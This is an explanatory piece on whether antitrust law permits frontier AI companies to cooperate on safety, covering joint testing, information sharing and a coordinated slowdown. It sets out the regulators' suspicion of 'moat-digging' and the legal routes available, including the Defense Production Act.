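- Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt the sharing of information about threats, as Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports.
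- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours, or guaranteed legal protection, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.
- The venture capital firm behind Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) would protect joint testing of models. But it wants exchanges of companies' future output and innovation plans to remain "highly suspect", and rivals could hardly agree on a pace without them.

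The think tank and the venture firm were responding to the FTC and the Justice Department, which are replacing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The previous guidelines date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers a wider range of cooperation, including joint testing, reports of near-misses, shared compute and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for cybersecurity information or issuing official guidance that the rule of reason applies to safety research done in good faith. Such guidance would help with joint research but do less for a pause, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, not the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

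By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which was much more than a waiver for conversations (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). By "moat-digging," the administration meant that established companies were trying to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

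The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do together. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A joint slowdown is a harder case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether the law should treat one as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

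Under existing law, companies can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer would not stop subscribers from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and giving those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials supervise the companies' meetings, which would partly address the fear of a private cartel.

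The suspicion about moats has some basis even if the companies are sincere. Suppose the leaders are a year ahead of a smaller rival and agree to work at half speed. If the agreement doesn't bind the rival, the rival gains six months on them every year and catches up after two years. The leaders would then have to speed up again or lose their position. Binding the rival too would keep it behind, which benefits the leaders whatever their motives.

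A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and they are allowed to lobby for it together. The rival would still be stuck in second place, but an elected government would have made that decision, and it could let the rival catch up before the limit applied. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China, so the same arithmetic would apply to them.
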